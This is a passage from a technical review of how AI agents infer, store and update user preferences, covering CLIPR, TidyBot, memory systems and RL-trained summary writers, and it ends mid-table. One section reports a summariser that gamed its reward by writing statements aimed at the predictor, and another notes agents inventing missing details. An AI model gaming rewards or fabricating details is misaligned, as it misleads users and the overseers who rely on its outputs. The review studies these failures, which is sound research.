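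A small test with quiz questions shows why the list of candidate answers matters. When the right answer was on the list, pairwise comparison found it every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely answer worked about 60% of the time. When the model wrote the list itself, both methods got only about a third right. In shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat simpler agents at a slightly higher cost. This comparison somewhat favors GOOD because it counts whichever version did better.

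A user's actions can also narrow down what they meant. If someone asks for "something refreshing" and then gets out the ice tray, coffee becomes much less likely. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) introduces BALI, a method for robots that combines stated preferences with observed actions and asks questions only when needed. BALI did significantly better than GOOD, and better than using either kind of evidence alone.

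### Can models uncover preferences by asking?

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., 2025) tests this with a benchmark of three tasks. In the first, the game 20 Questions, the model has to identify a hidden object. In the other two, it answers a question or summarises a text for a simulated user with up to three hidden preferences. The model asks one question per turn and then attempts the task. The conversation ends when an LLM judge finds that the attempt satisfies every preference, or when the turns run out. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o-mini.

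| Task | Case | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions (up to 20 turns) | Fruit, category known | 93% | 8.4 |
| | Fruit, category unknown | 20% | 19.3 |
| Answering a question (up to 10 turns) | Medical care, three preferences | 93% | 3.6 |
| | Restaurants, one preference | 90% | 2.8 |
| | Restaurants, three preferences | 40% | 7.4 |
| | Shopping, three preferences | 27% | 8.5 |
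| Summarising (up to 10 turns) | News, three preferences | 80% | 3.8 |
| | Patents, three preferences | 64% | 6.5 |

The averages count each failed conversation as taking the maximum number of turns, so they don't show how early the successes came. Successful shopping conversations took only about 4.4 turns on average. Extra turns therefore seem to have helped little, probably because the model was asking about the wrong things. In one case, a user who avoided spicy food wanted restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini started with broad questions and discovered this preference on its third turn, while Qwen2.5-7B asked about regional dishes and festivals first and needed five turns.

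The high scores for medical care overstate how well the models learned users' preferences. Mistral-7B satisfied all three preferences in 93% of those cases, asking fewer than two questions on average when it succeeded. Some users' answers may have revealed several preferences at once, but a sensible generic reply probably satisfied others by luck. The judge could also pass a reply by mistake on any turn. Stronger models that reviewed the judge's work rated it as following its instructions in only 74% of conversations.

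Tsaknakis and colleagues also let the user comment on a draft summary instead of answering the question. This raised GPT-4o-mini's success on patents from 64% to 100%. The simulated user had precisely defined preferences, but people may also find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to describe a good one in advance. All four models in the benchmark were small and released before 2025, so current models may well do better.

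### When to ask and when to infer

A question is worth asking only if the expected improvement is greater than the bother to the user. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of how agents should treat apparent changes in a user's preferences, gives a simple rule: ask when

$$e > \kappa + \varepsilon$$

Here $e$ is the chance of error without asking, $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the answer is misleading, and $\kappa$ is how much the question bothers the user as a fraction of how much an error would. In the drink example, $e$ is 0.25 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for the question about flavour. The assistant should therefore ask the flavour question if it would bother the user less than 15% as much as the wrong drink would.

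This rule treats each decision separately, but one answer can help with many decisions. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models this with two groups of users who tend to want opposite things. Suppose a trip involves six yes-or-no choices, and 90% of travellers want one option every time while the rest always want the other. A traveller's score is the number of choices the system gets right minus the number of questions it asks. If the system asks nothing, it follows the majority, and the average score is 5.4. One question is enough to identify the traveller's group, so asking it gives everyone a score of 5. A system that maximises the average score will therefore ask nothing and get all six choices wrong for 10% of travellers.

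Asking is also less useful when a user's preferences are uncorrelated. If a taste for museums doesn't predict a taste in restaurants, a question about museums helps only with choosing museums.

Park and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The system had to guess each person's two favorite kinds, and each question it asked lowered its score by 0.3 of a correct guess. Four questions gave the best average score. As the researchers gave more weight to the worst-served people, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. The exact numbers depend on the chosen penalty, but the test shows that a designer cannot set the number of questions without deciding how much unusual users matter.

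Current agents tend to ask users too few questions. *iPrefBench* found this for agents that operate phones, and *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes similar results in other settings, including agents that invent missing details instead of asking. Two recent systems use more explicit procedures. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) has a model list the possible answers that would change what it does, estimate the probability of each, and write four closed questions to distinguish them. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) limits the agent to one short question at a time and forbids questions about anything it could look up.

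### Do questions create the preferences they find?

Most of these methods assume that the user already has a preference. Ma and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences while someone is eliciting them. Someone with no view about flavour may form one when the assistant asks about it. If the assistant had asked about health instead, the same person might have chosen water. The system would then store a preference created by its own wording as if the user had already held it.

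In GATE, Li and colleagues tested whether being interviewed by a model shifts people's later judgements. They compared people who had been interviewed with people who had only written a paragraph, and found no shift. This is reassuring, but they compared the share of each group that answered yes, so individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Writing a paragraph may also lead people to construct preferences. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

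Questions can also change how people treat the plan that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. These participants were more satisfied with the assistant's recommendations, but they spent less time checking them and accepted more of them unchanged, including some that broke a stated requirement. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. The recommendations also reflected their answers, so the questions may not explain the whole effect. Still, a user's acceptance of a plan after answering questions is weaker evidence that the plan is right than it seems.

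Ma and colleagues respond to the objection by letting the set of goals change during the conversation. This keeps the record of goals up to date, but it cannot show whether the agent influenced the user to change their mind.

Helping someone form a preference can be useful in itself. The traveller who could not say how much restaurant quality to give up for a lower price needed to see some real restaurants first. But a system may mistake an answer given in one situation for a lasting preference. It can reduce this risk by asking again later in different words, or by offering a choice without a question and checking whether the user picks the same thing. Until then, it should store the answer as provisional, along with the question that produced it.

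## Writing preferences as rules and correcting them

If a user says they would like iced tea today, the system learns one fact about one drink. A rule such as "Always serve drinks cold" is more useful because a planner can apply it to drinks the user hasn't mentioned. But the rule may be wrong for some of them, so a system that stores preferences as rules needs a way to find and correct its mistakes.

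### Summarising labelled examples

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova et al., 2023) uses a language model to write rules for a robot that tidies rooms. The user tells the robot where a few objects belong. For example, a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. From these examples, the model writes the rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes go in the closet. It then uses only this rule to decide where new objects go.

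In a text-only test with 96 sets of preferences, TidyBot chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects. The same model got 78.5% right when it worked directly from the examples without summarizing them first, and in the clothing case it put black socks in the drawer with the white ones. Summaries written by a person raised accuracy to 97.5%, so the model's own summaries lost a little information. An older model did much worse (75.7%), partly because its summaries tended to list the example objects instead of naming a category.

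On a real robot, TidyBot put away 85.0% of objects correctly. The failures came from locating, recognising and handling the objects, and none came from the rules.

This approach can fail because a few examples can fit more than one rule. The clothing examples also fit "Put dark shirts in the closet and everything else in the drawer", which would send black socks to the drawer. Asking the user one question would show which rule is right, but TidyBot does not ask questions.

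### How CLIPR writes rules

Hyk and Saisubramanian's CLIPR replaces the labelled examples with a conversation. It starts with ten or eleven example requests, each with a list of possible actions but no sign of which one the user would pick. It then follows four steps:

1. The model looks for preference dimensions on which the listed actions differ and which the conversation has not settled. If some requests offer both hot and cold drinks, temperature is one.
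2. It asks the user about one of these dimensions and adds the answer to the conversation.
3. It repeats these steps until it judges that it knows enough or reaches the limit of ten questions.
4. It writes a numbered list of rules based on the conversation and the example requests.

The examples keep the questions relevant, but they also limit what CLIPR can learn. If every example is about snacks, CLIPR is unlikely to ask about drinks.

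Writing preferences as rules can also lose details that GATE's transcripts preserve. In one of Hyk and Saisubramanian's examples, a user on a diet says they want healthy food but like sweet things, and would ideally have both. The resulting rule ranks healthy food above indulgent food and leaves out sweetness. A planner using this rule has no basis for choosing strawberries over carrots.

A model can misapply even a clear rule. In another example, the rules call for cold drinks and no caffeine after lunch, and the user asks for a drink at three in the afternoon. The options are hot coffee, iced tea and cola. The model picks the iced tea and labels it "non-caffeinated style", although ordinary iced tea contains caffeine. Iced tea is probably the best of the three, but the model should have detected that no option satisfied every rule.

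### Deciding when to consult the user again

Once it has rules, CLIPR makes decisions in batches and records the accuracy of each batch, which is the share of decisions that match the user's preferred action. A component called the critic then decides whether to look for a problem with the rules. It compares the latest accuracy $acc_B$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the batch accuracies so far, and intervenes if

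$$\mu - acc_B > \alpha\sigma$$

The sensitivity $\alpha$ sets how unusual a drop must be for the critic to intervene, and is 1.5 in the main experiments. The critic always intervenes after the first batch, when there is no earlier batch to compare it with.

Suppose five batches of 25 decisions have accuracies of 0.80, 0.84, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.40. The mean is 0.736 and the population standard deviation is 0.169, so the threshold is $1.5 \times 0.169 = 0.253$. The latest accuracy is 0.336 below the mean, which exceeds the threshold, so the critic intervenes and consults the user.

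The test is harder to pass than it looks, because the printed algorithm adds the latest batch to the history before it calculates the mean and standard deviation. A bad batch therefore lowers the mean and widens the spread. The most extreme case is one in which the first $n-1$ batches all have the same accuracy and the latest is lower by some amount $d$. Then

$$\mu - acc_B = \frac{(n-1)\,d}{n}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{n-1}\;d}{n}, \qquad \frac{\mu - acc_B}{\sigma} = \sqrt{n-1}$$

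The size of the drop cancels out, so no drop can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations. The limit is 1 for two batches, 1.41 for three and 1.73 for four. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and a check after every batch, the critic intervenes after the first batch and cannot intervene again until the fourth, even if every decision in the second and third is wrong.

The critic can also miss a lasting fall in accuracy. If the sixth batch in the example also scores 0.40, the mean falls to 0.680 and the standard deviation rises to 0.199. The drop of 0.280 is now below the threshold of 0.298, so the critic does nothing. If the first consultation did not fix the rules, the system may keep making the same mistakes because low accuracy no longer counts as unusual.

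Leaving the latest batch out of the history would help, but it could make the test too sensitive. The first four batches have a standard deviation of only 0.02, so an accuracy of 0.78 in the fifth would trigger it, even though chance alone typically moves the accuracy of a 25-decision batch by about 0.08. A simple addition would be a fixed minimum, such as consulting the user whenever accuracy is below 0.70 for two batches in a row.

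### Checking a revision before using it

After an unusual drop, a language model first looks at the overall accuracy of the latest batch and decides whether the failures are worth investigating. If so, it reads the recent decisions and writes a question for the user. If it decides that the user's answer justifies a change, it writes a complete new list of rules. In one example, a general rule about healthy options becomes a rule that drinks should be healthy and cold.

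CLIPR then replays the decisions it has made since the rules last changed, and adopts the new list only if the new list does at least as well on them as the old one. To test this check, Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user contradict its own preferences and change its answers from one turn to the next. CLIPR rejected 25 of the 33 resulting revisions. Compared with accepting every revision, the check raised accuracy by 6.0 percentage points on kitchen requests, 1.8 on tidying and 11.1 on fetching objects. The eight revisions it accepted may still have had errors that the replayed decisions did not reveal.

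The reliability of this kind of check depends on the cases it uses. *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (2026) describes a similar system that tests rewritten rules on examples it has set aside, which for one user were eight news articles. A revision raised accuracy from 0.875 to 1.000, a difference of one article, and the rules then stopped changing. One of them assigned articles that mention Hillary Clinton to politics, as most people would. With so few cases, the check can reject a disastrous revision but can't reliably choose between two similar lists of rules. The system's rules also predicted a user's ratings less accurately than the user's past ratings did, so it may be better to keep some examples as well as the rules.

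CLIPR's check also needs more feedback than a user is likely to give. To replay a decision, the system needs the action the user would have preferred, not just whether they liked the one it chose. If the user sends back a coffee, the system has no record of whether water would have been right. The datasets supplied the preferred action for every decision in the experiments, but at home the user would have to supply it. If they drank an unwanted coffee out of politeness, the system would record a false success. Asking about only a sample of decisions would be less tiresome for the user, but the system would take longer to detect a problem.

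### How CLIPR compares with other methods

Hyk and Saisubramanian adapted three existing datasets for the main tests. AmbiK contains ambiguous requests to a kitchen robot. Housekeep asks where household objects belong. Mobile Manipulation asks a robot to fetch things for a user with strict rankings, such as Coke over Pepsi over Sprite. They compared CLIPR with eight alternatives:

- a model with no information about the user
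- a model with example requests but no answers
- a model with example requests and the correct answers
- TidyBot
- GATE
- two versions of CIPHER, which differ in how they measure similarity
- Introspective Planning, which reasons from a stored set of worked examples.

CLIPR was the most accurate method on Housekeep and Mobile Manipulation, although one version of CIPHER came close on Housekeep. CLIPR had only the conversation to start from, but on AmbiK it matched the model that received correct answers with its examples.

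CLIPR also did better than GATE on all three datasets. Hyk and Saisubramanian take this as evidence that rules are more useful than a raw transcript. But CLIPR could revise its rules after mistakes, while GATE kept its original transcript, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of writing rules from the benefit of correcting them.

The results on a fourth dataset, KitchenAmbig, also raise doubts about this explanation. The dataset has 14 decisions similar to the example requests and 41 that involve new objects, new social situations or settings outside the kitchen. The table shows accuracy averaged across four language models, with a simulated user.

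| Method | Similar decisions | New kinds of decision |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| GATE | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Examples with correct answers | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| CIPHER, comparing meaning | 75.0% | 92.7% |
| CIPHER, comparing spelling | 73.2% | 92.7% |
| No information about the user | 55.4% | 78.7% |

CLIPR and GATE did about equally well here. The new kinds of decision were also easier to guess, since a model given no information about the user got 78.7% of them right. CLIPR's 97.6% is therefore weaker evidence of transfer than it appears.

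### The saving in model calls

Hyk and Saisubramanian report that CLIPR used up to 96% fewer model calls than CIPHER. They measure efficiency as

$$E = \frac{A \times N}{C}$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $N$ the number of decisions and $C$ the number of calls. CIPHER scored between 3% and 8% of CLIPR's efficiency on the three main datasets.

Much of the difference probably comes from batching. CLIPR makes ten decisions in one call, while CIPHER normally uses two calls per decision, one to merge relevant preferences and one to decide. Excluding calls for learning, the 309 decisions in Mobile Manipulation take 31 calls for CLIPR and about 618 for CIPHER. If requests arrived one at a time, as they would in a kitchen, CLIPR would need 309 calls, about half as many as CIPHER, which is a much smaller reduction than 96%.

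### Bad starting rules and other models' rules

A short conversation can easily produce poor rules, so Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR starting with no rules and starting with rules that stated the opposite of each preference. In both cases, accuracy on all three main datasets was significantly higher with CLIPR's feedback loop than without it.

The automatic intervention after the first batch probably matters a great deal. Consistently wrong rules produce consistently low accuracy, which the later tests do not flag as unusual. If the first conversation with the user goes badly, CLIPR may therefore not start another.

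Another experiment tested whether one model can use rules that another has learned. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano each made decisions with rules from the other three. Many of these rules worked well, and some worked better than the model's own, but the results depended on the dataset and the pair of models. A developer who wants a strong model to write the rules and a cheaper one to apply them should test that pair.

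### Synthetic users and single choices

Apart from a study with 30 participants, all the evidence for CLIPR comes from synthetic users. Each main dataset has a single preference profile, so the tests cover hundreds of decisions but only three synthetic users. Hyk and Saisubramanian acknowledge that the tests show whether a method can recover a known profile, not whether the profile resembles a real person's preferences.

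The user profiles may also favour CLIPR. The AmbiK profile is a list of 57 rules, which should be easier for a method that writes rules to recover than a real person's less consistent habits. In Housekeep, the user's preferred place for an object is the one that human annotators most often found acceptable. That makes the user more typical than most people, and a model could get many answers right through common sense.

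Every task is also a single choice from a list. Hyk and Saisubramanian expect the same rules to work for open-ended decisions but did not test this. Even small errors would add up over a long plan. Rules may also help less with ordering the steps of a plan. In Xu and colleagues' household tests, models made many ordering errors even when given the true preference in writing.

### When preferences change

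CLIPR assumes that preferences are relatively stable, which is often reasonable. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 cases in which a user showed a sustained interest in a category of online content. In 77% of cases, the user kept coming back to the category, while in 13% the interest faded. These figures measure engagement, which depends partly on what the platform showed users, but they suggest that a system in use for months will need to drop some of what it has learned.

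CLIPR's check on revisions makes it difficult to adapt when a user's preference changes. Suppose CLIPR has made 40 decisions about drinks since its rules last changed. The user wanted a cold drink the first 30 times and a hot one the last ten. The old rule, "Always serve drinks cold", gets 30 of the 40 decisions right, and the new rule, "Always serve drinks hot", gets only ten. CLIPR will reject the new rule until the user has wanted hot drinks as often as cold ones. By then, CLIPR's low accuracy may no longer look unusual enough for it to consult the user. Replaying only recent decisions would reduce the delay but make the check less reliable.

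Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested a simpler way to update preferences. Their agent stores short notes about each user. When new feedback closely matches an existing note, a language model rewrites that note. Otherwise, the agent adds a new one. The agent first learned the preferences of simulated users, then learned again after the researchers changed those preferences. The table shows how often the agent succeeded in tests after each learning period.

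| Agent | Household tasks, original preferences | Household tasks, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Gets feedback after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that asked questions only before acting ended up doing worse than an agent with no memory. Once it had noted the user's favourite drink, it saw no ambiguity and stopped asking, so it never learned that the favourite had changed. Feedback after a mistake corrected this. Liang and colleagues also prove that an agent can limit itself to one mistake per change if each correction reveals the right action and the agent updates immediately. In practice, even the best agent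 failed about 30% of the time. This may be because each user had many preferences and exceptions, and a single correction reveals only one of them.

Rewriting a note erases the old preference, which the system may need again. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, instead move it to an archive that the agent does not normally consult. Each stored item has a topic, such as drink temperature, and a value, such as cold. TEPA counts the observations that support the value ($s$) and those that contradict it ($f$), and estimates the chance that it is still valid:

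$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA archives the item if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. For a preference with ten supporting observations, this would take 25 contradictions. TEPA therefore also has a faster rule, which archives the item when its recent success rate falls below 0.34 over at least three outcomes. If this rate is computed over the last three outcomes, two contradictions are enough to archive the item, but one, such as a single hot drink on a cold day, is not.

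In a test where the correct choice of tool reversed, an agent that kept all its memories succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory and 95.0% for TEPA. But the agents in this test were fixed programs, not language models, and they were given the topic of each observation. A person who asks for "something warming" doesn't say that their drink temperature preference has changed. In another test, a language model answered questions about facts that had changed, and replacing the old value worked as well as TEPA. TEPA's archive may be useful mainly for explaining or restoring an earlier preference.

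More detailed records could help a planner tell a lasting change from an exception. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo et al., 2026) trains a model to record each preference with its evidence, scope and status. The scope might limit a request for oat milk to one delivery. The status is "active", "superseded" by a newer preference, or "retracted" because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. For each new request, the model rereads the user's history and records only the relevant preferences.

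On questions about simulated users whose preferences change, one agent with HabitusMem chose the right answer 53.7% of the time, compared with 48.9% with the best competing compact memory and 56.9% with the full history. The labels contributed little, as a version trained to write plain bullet points was only 1.3 percentage points less accurate. Hiding the current request from the memory-writing model lowered accuracy by about 14 points. Lu and colleagues note that the system still has trouble with retracted preferences.

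A system that searches old records for relevant text can easily retrieve an outdated preference. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows one user who stops liking spicy food and pork. A memory that a language model regularly rewrote had crossed out both preferences, and it scored 0.18 higher over her 20 tasks than a memory that retrieved past records. This result comes from only one user, but rewriting also did better in a larger test.

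*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed four simulated users through 99 sessions covering four months. Each user had preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as whether it should act without asking, and five of these preferences changed for each user. An assistant passed only if it chose correctly both before and after a change, so one with fixed habits would always fail. Assistants with a regularly rewritten notes file passed 25.4% of the time, compared with 11.2% for those with no memory and 10.8% to 15.0% for those that retrieved old records. Assistants that were told the current preference passed 98.3% of the time, which shows that they could follow an up-to-date preference but rarely got one from memory.

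The notes file also caused a new kind of error. One user wanted to handle one task at a time in their personal life but preferred a different arrangement at work. The assistant recorded the personal preference as a general rule and applied it at work. When users had different preferences in the two settings, assistants with the notes file got both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for those with no memory.

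A system could reduce such errors by recording where and when each rule applies, and by asking a short question when new evidence contradicts a rule. If someone who has always wanted cold drinks asks for hot chocolate in January, the assistant could ask whether they want hot drinks all winter or just today. From either answer, it would learn how widely to apply the new rule, and it could keep the old one for the summer.

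## Training a model to write preference summaries

Most of the systems so far prompt a ready-made language model to write down a user's preferences. Such a model hasn't been trained to identify which details will matter later. If a user drank iced tea and lemonade all week, it might write "enjoys a variety of refreshing drinks", which is true but doesn't help a planner choose between tea and water. Training can make the summaries more useful if there is a way to score them.

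One option is to score a summary by how well another model can predict the user's next choice from it. *RLPF* (2024) rewarded a summary when a language model with fixed weights correctly predicted the user's next activity from it. Liu and colleagues extended this idea in AlignXplore+, a summary-writing model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained in two stages.

### Building examples to imitate

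AlignXplore+ treats a user's history as a series of choices. Each choice has a context $c$, an option $p$ the user preferred, and an option $n$ they passed over. In a news app, $p$ might be a headline the user clicked and $n$ one they ignored.

When a model summarises such a history directly, the result is often generic or fixated on one interest. Liu and colleagues therefore built their training examples around later choices, using a larger model, Qwen3-32B, for each step:

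1. The model receives the early part of a history and the two options from a later choice, but not the user's answer. It writes a summary of the preferences that bear on this choice. The researchers repeat this for up to five later choices.
2. The model tries to predict each choice from the summary written for it. The researchers discard summaries that lead to a wrong prediction, and drop any user with fewer than three left.
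3. The model merges the remaining summaries into one. The researchers keep the merged summary only if it predicts at least 80% of the choices it is tested on.

Suppose someone later picks iced tea over hot tea, and lemonade over water. The summary of the first choice would probably mention temperature and that of the second would mention flavour, so the merged summary would cover both.

Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-8B to imitate about 540,000 of these summaries. Some examples update an earlier summary with newer choices, so the model also learns to do this.

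Liu and colleagues used only later choices that a small trained model could already predict from the history with at least 90% confidence. This avoids teaching the summary-writing model to explain accidental clicks, but it probably also removes many out-of-character choices, such as hot chocolate on a cold day, that would teach it about exceptions.

### Rewarding summaries that predict choices

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several summaries of the same history, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reward for a summary $P$ is

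$$r(P) = p_M(p \succ n \mid P, c)$$

Here $M$ is the reader model, a language model that assigns a probability to each option given the summary and the context. The reward is the probability it assigns to the user's actual choice. This is more informative than *RLPF*'s reward for a right answer, because it distinguishes a summary that yields a probability of 55% from one that yields 90%.

A summary can predict the next choice well and still be a poor starting point for updates. Liu and colleagues try to account for this with a cumulative reward. The model writes $G$ early summaries, selects one at random and writes $G$ updates of it using newer choices. An update $P'_j$ earns only its own reward, based on a still later choice. An early summary $P_i$ earns

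$$R(P_i) = r(P_i) + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(P'_j)$$

The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the updates count.

As an example with invented numbers, let $G = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. The first early summary is "Usually has iced tea" and the second is "Likes cold drinks with flavour". The user's next choice is iced tea over coffee, to which the reader gives a probability of 0.8 with the first summary and 0.7 with the second. The model happens to select the second summary for updating. The later choice is lemonade over water, and the two updates earn 0.9 and 0.7, an average of 0.8. The bonus is therefore $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$:

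$$R(P_1) = 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, \qquad R(P_2) = 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1$$

The first summary still scores higher, even though the updates came from the second. The formula as printed gives every early summary the same bonus, so the bonus can't change their ranking. Training then normalizes each reward using the mean and standard deviation of its group, so the bonus cancels out if the early summaries form their own group.

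The code may differ from the formula. If only the selected summary got the bonus, the totals would be 0.8 and 1.1, and the second summary would win. But it would also have won if its updates had averaged just 0.3, so this version would be noisy. A fairer comparison would update every early summary separately. With $G = 4$, the value Liu and colleagues used, this would take 20 summaries per user instead of eight.

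The basic reward also favours overstatement. Suppose a user picks the cold drink 70% of the time. "Usually prefers cold drinks" might lead the reader to give cold drinks a probability of 0.7, for an average reward of $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. "Always wants cold drinks" might raise that probability to 1, for an average reward of 0.70. The overstatement does no harm if the reader only has to pick a drink, since cold is the better guess either way. But a planner weighing a cold drink against a cheaper one that isn't cold would give temperature too much weight.

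### What each stage contributes

Liu and colleagues retrained the model without each part of the method in turn. The table shows accuracy on AlignX, a set of forum discussions in which the reader must pick the reply a user preferred, and average accuracy over AlignX and seven other tests. The model either summarised the whole history at once or summarised the first half and then updated the summary with the second half.

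| Version | AlignX, whole history | Average, whole history | AlignX, with an update | Average, with an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 62.7% | 73.6% | 62.9% | 72.8% |
| Supervised stage only | 65.0% | 73.7% | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 64.7% | 74.2% | 66.5% | 72.6% |
| Both, with no credit for updates | 73.7% | 75.8% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Both, with credit for updates | 75.0% | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.8% |

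Neither stage alone improves accuracy on AlignX much, but together they raise it by more than ten points. Without the supervised stage, rewards did not rise steadily during reinforcement learning, and the model tended to add a few preferences to the end of a summary instead of revising it.

Liu and colleagues consider the credit for updates vital when the model has to update its summaries. But it adds only about one point to the average, with or without an update. Given the problem with the formula, some of this gain may come from variation between training runs.

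The selection of training data also matters. For reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues favoured choices that a small model predicted much better after training than before, since these are less likely to be guessable from common sense. In an experiment with a tenth of the data, using their selection methods for both stages improved the choice of replies by two to three points over random selection.

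### What a summary leaves out

AlignXplore+ averages 75.10% across nine tests, including one that involves writing replies. Qwen3-8B without the extra training averages 72.12%, and DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, averages 73.58%. AlignXplore+'s average is good for a small model, but results differ greatly between tests.

The table compares AlignXplore+ with two ways of using the raw history. TALLRec is also based on Qwen3-8B but is trained to predict choices directly from the history. The other two columns both use Qwen3-8B without extra training as the reader, and differ only in whether it receives the raw history or the summary.

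| Test | TALLRec, raw history | Ordinary reader, raw history | Ordinary reader, AlignXplore+ summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (MIND) | 81.96 | 63.03 | 71.36 |
| Books (Amazon) | 94.91 | 84.05 | 86.39 |
| Films (MovieLens) | 97.90 | 88.57 | 75.80 |
| Replies, from long dialogues (PersonaMem) | 64.36 | 61.40 | 58.08 |
| Forum replies (AlignX) | 66.30 | 59.63 | 75.03 |
| Replies, by informativeness | 51.66 | 46.84 | 78.07 |
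| Replies, by style | 70.16 | 42.33 | 86.33 |
| Replies, by expertise | 60.16 | 38.33 | 82.50 |
| Writing replies (HiCUPID) | 47.41 | 47.02 | 62.42 |

TALLRec does better on four of the nine tests, including films, where it leads by 22 points. Some of its advantage comes from training the reader, not from the raw history. But on films and long dialogues, even the ordinary reader does better with the raw history, so the summary must have lost something useful. For films, this may be specific titles, since a summary like "likes popular action films" leaves out that someone has already seen the first two films in a series.

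The summary's advantage is largest on informativeness, style and expertise. On these, the ordinary reader did worse with the raw history than it would have by guessing between two replies, evidently because it used the history badly. A summary written from the history alone cannot add information about the user, so it can only help by making the existing information easier to use.

This suggests that better readers should need summaries less, and another experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this. With GPT-OSS-20B as the reader, the raw history beat AlignXplore+'s summary on five of eight tests, including all three in which the ordinary reader had done worse than guessing. The summary still helped greatly with long dialogues, raising accuracy from 21.9% with the raw history to 65.6%.

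Giving a model more of a user's history can also make its predictions worse. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) found that adding records sometimes reduced accuracy in predicting how persuasive a user would find a message, and that a generated profile worked substantially better than raw records. A developer should therefore test the summary against the raw history with the planner that will use it, and repeat the test when the planner changes.

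### Summaries that game the reward

A model trained to make a reader more confident may learn to do so without describing the user any better. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report this problem in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*. At LinkedIn, they trained a small model to summarise members' profiles and job searches, and a larger model predicted from each summary whether the member would apply for a particular job.

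In one version, the reward was the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. With this reward, the summaries began to address the predictor instead of describing the member, with statements such as "the relevance score for these job types is extremely high". A reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one produced more accurate and concise summaries.

The way the rewards are calculated may explain part of the difference. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the log-probability reward by 0.70, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 increases it by only 0.04. This favors making already confident predictions even more confident. AlignXplore+'s reward increases by 0.01 in both cases, so it should be less prone to this bias.

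The summaries also kept getting longer until the researchers added a length penalty. For a summary of $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the penalty is $0.00001 \times (L - 150)^2$ when $L$ is more than 150, so a summary of 250 tokens loses 0.1. This kept the length at around 150 tokens.

The best summaries helped LinkedIn's system predict which jobs members would click. The system scored 0.769 with the summaries and 0.747 with raw text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison favours the summaries, because the raw text was limited to 750 tokens while the summary writer received about 5,000 on average. In a two-week live test with real users, the summaries produced a small increase in job applications, 1.2% over LinkedIn's hand-designed features.

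### Training the writer and the generator with one objective

In AlignXplore+, the reader only has to recognise the better option. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, score summaries by their effect on a generator, the model that writes the response. POPI uses the following loss, which training tries to reduce, for both the summary writer and the generator:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_c) - s(y_r)]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{q(y \mid x, z)}{q_0(y \mid x)}$$

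The user's request is $x$, the summary is $z$, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the responses the user chose and rejected. The score $s(y)$ compares $q$, the generator's probability of writing $y$ given the summary, with $q_0$, a fixed reference model's probability of writing $y$ without it. As in the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls when the summary raises the probability of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one.

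This loss also penalises the overstatement that AlignXplore+'s reward favours. If a user picks the cold drink 70% of the time, the average loss is 0.61 when the model gives cold drinks a probability of 0.7, but 1.39 when it gives them 0.99.

Both models are trained with the same loss, but in two stages. Chen and colleagues first keep the generator fixed and train the summary writer by reinforcement learning. They can then train the generator to use the finished summaries. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the resulting responses to suit the user better than a response written with no information about the user. The tasks are scientific explanations for people with different levels of education (ELIX), media reviews (Review), and conversations with users who have detailed fictional personas (Roleplay).

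| Information given to the generator | Generator trained? | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
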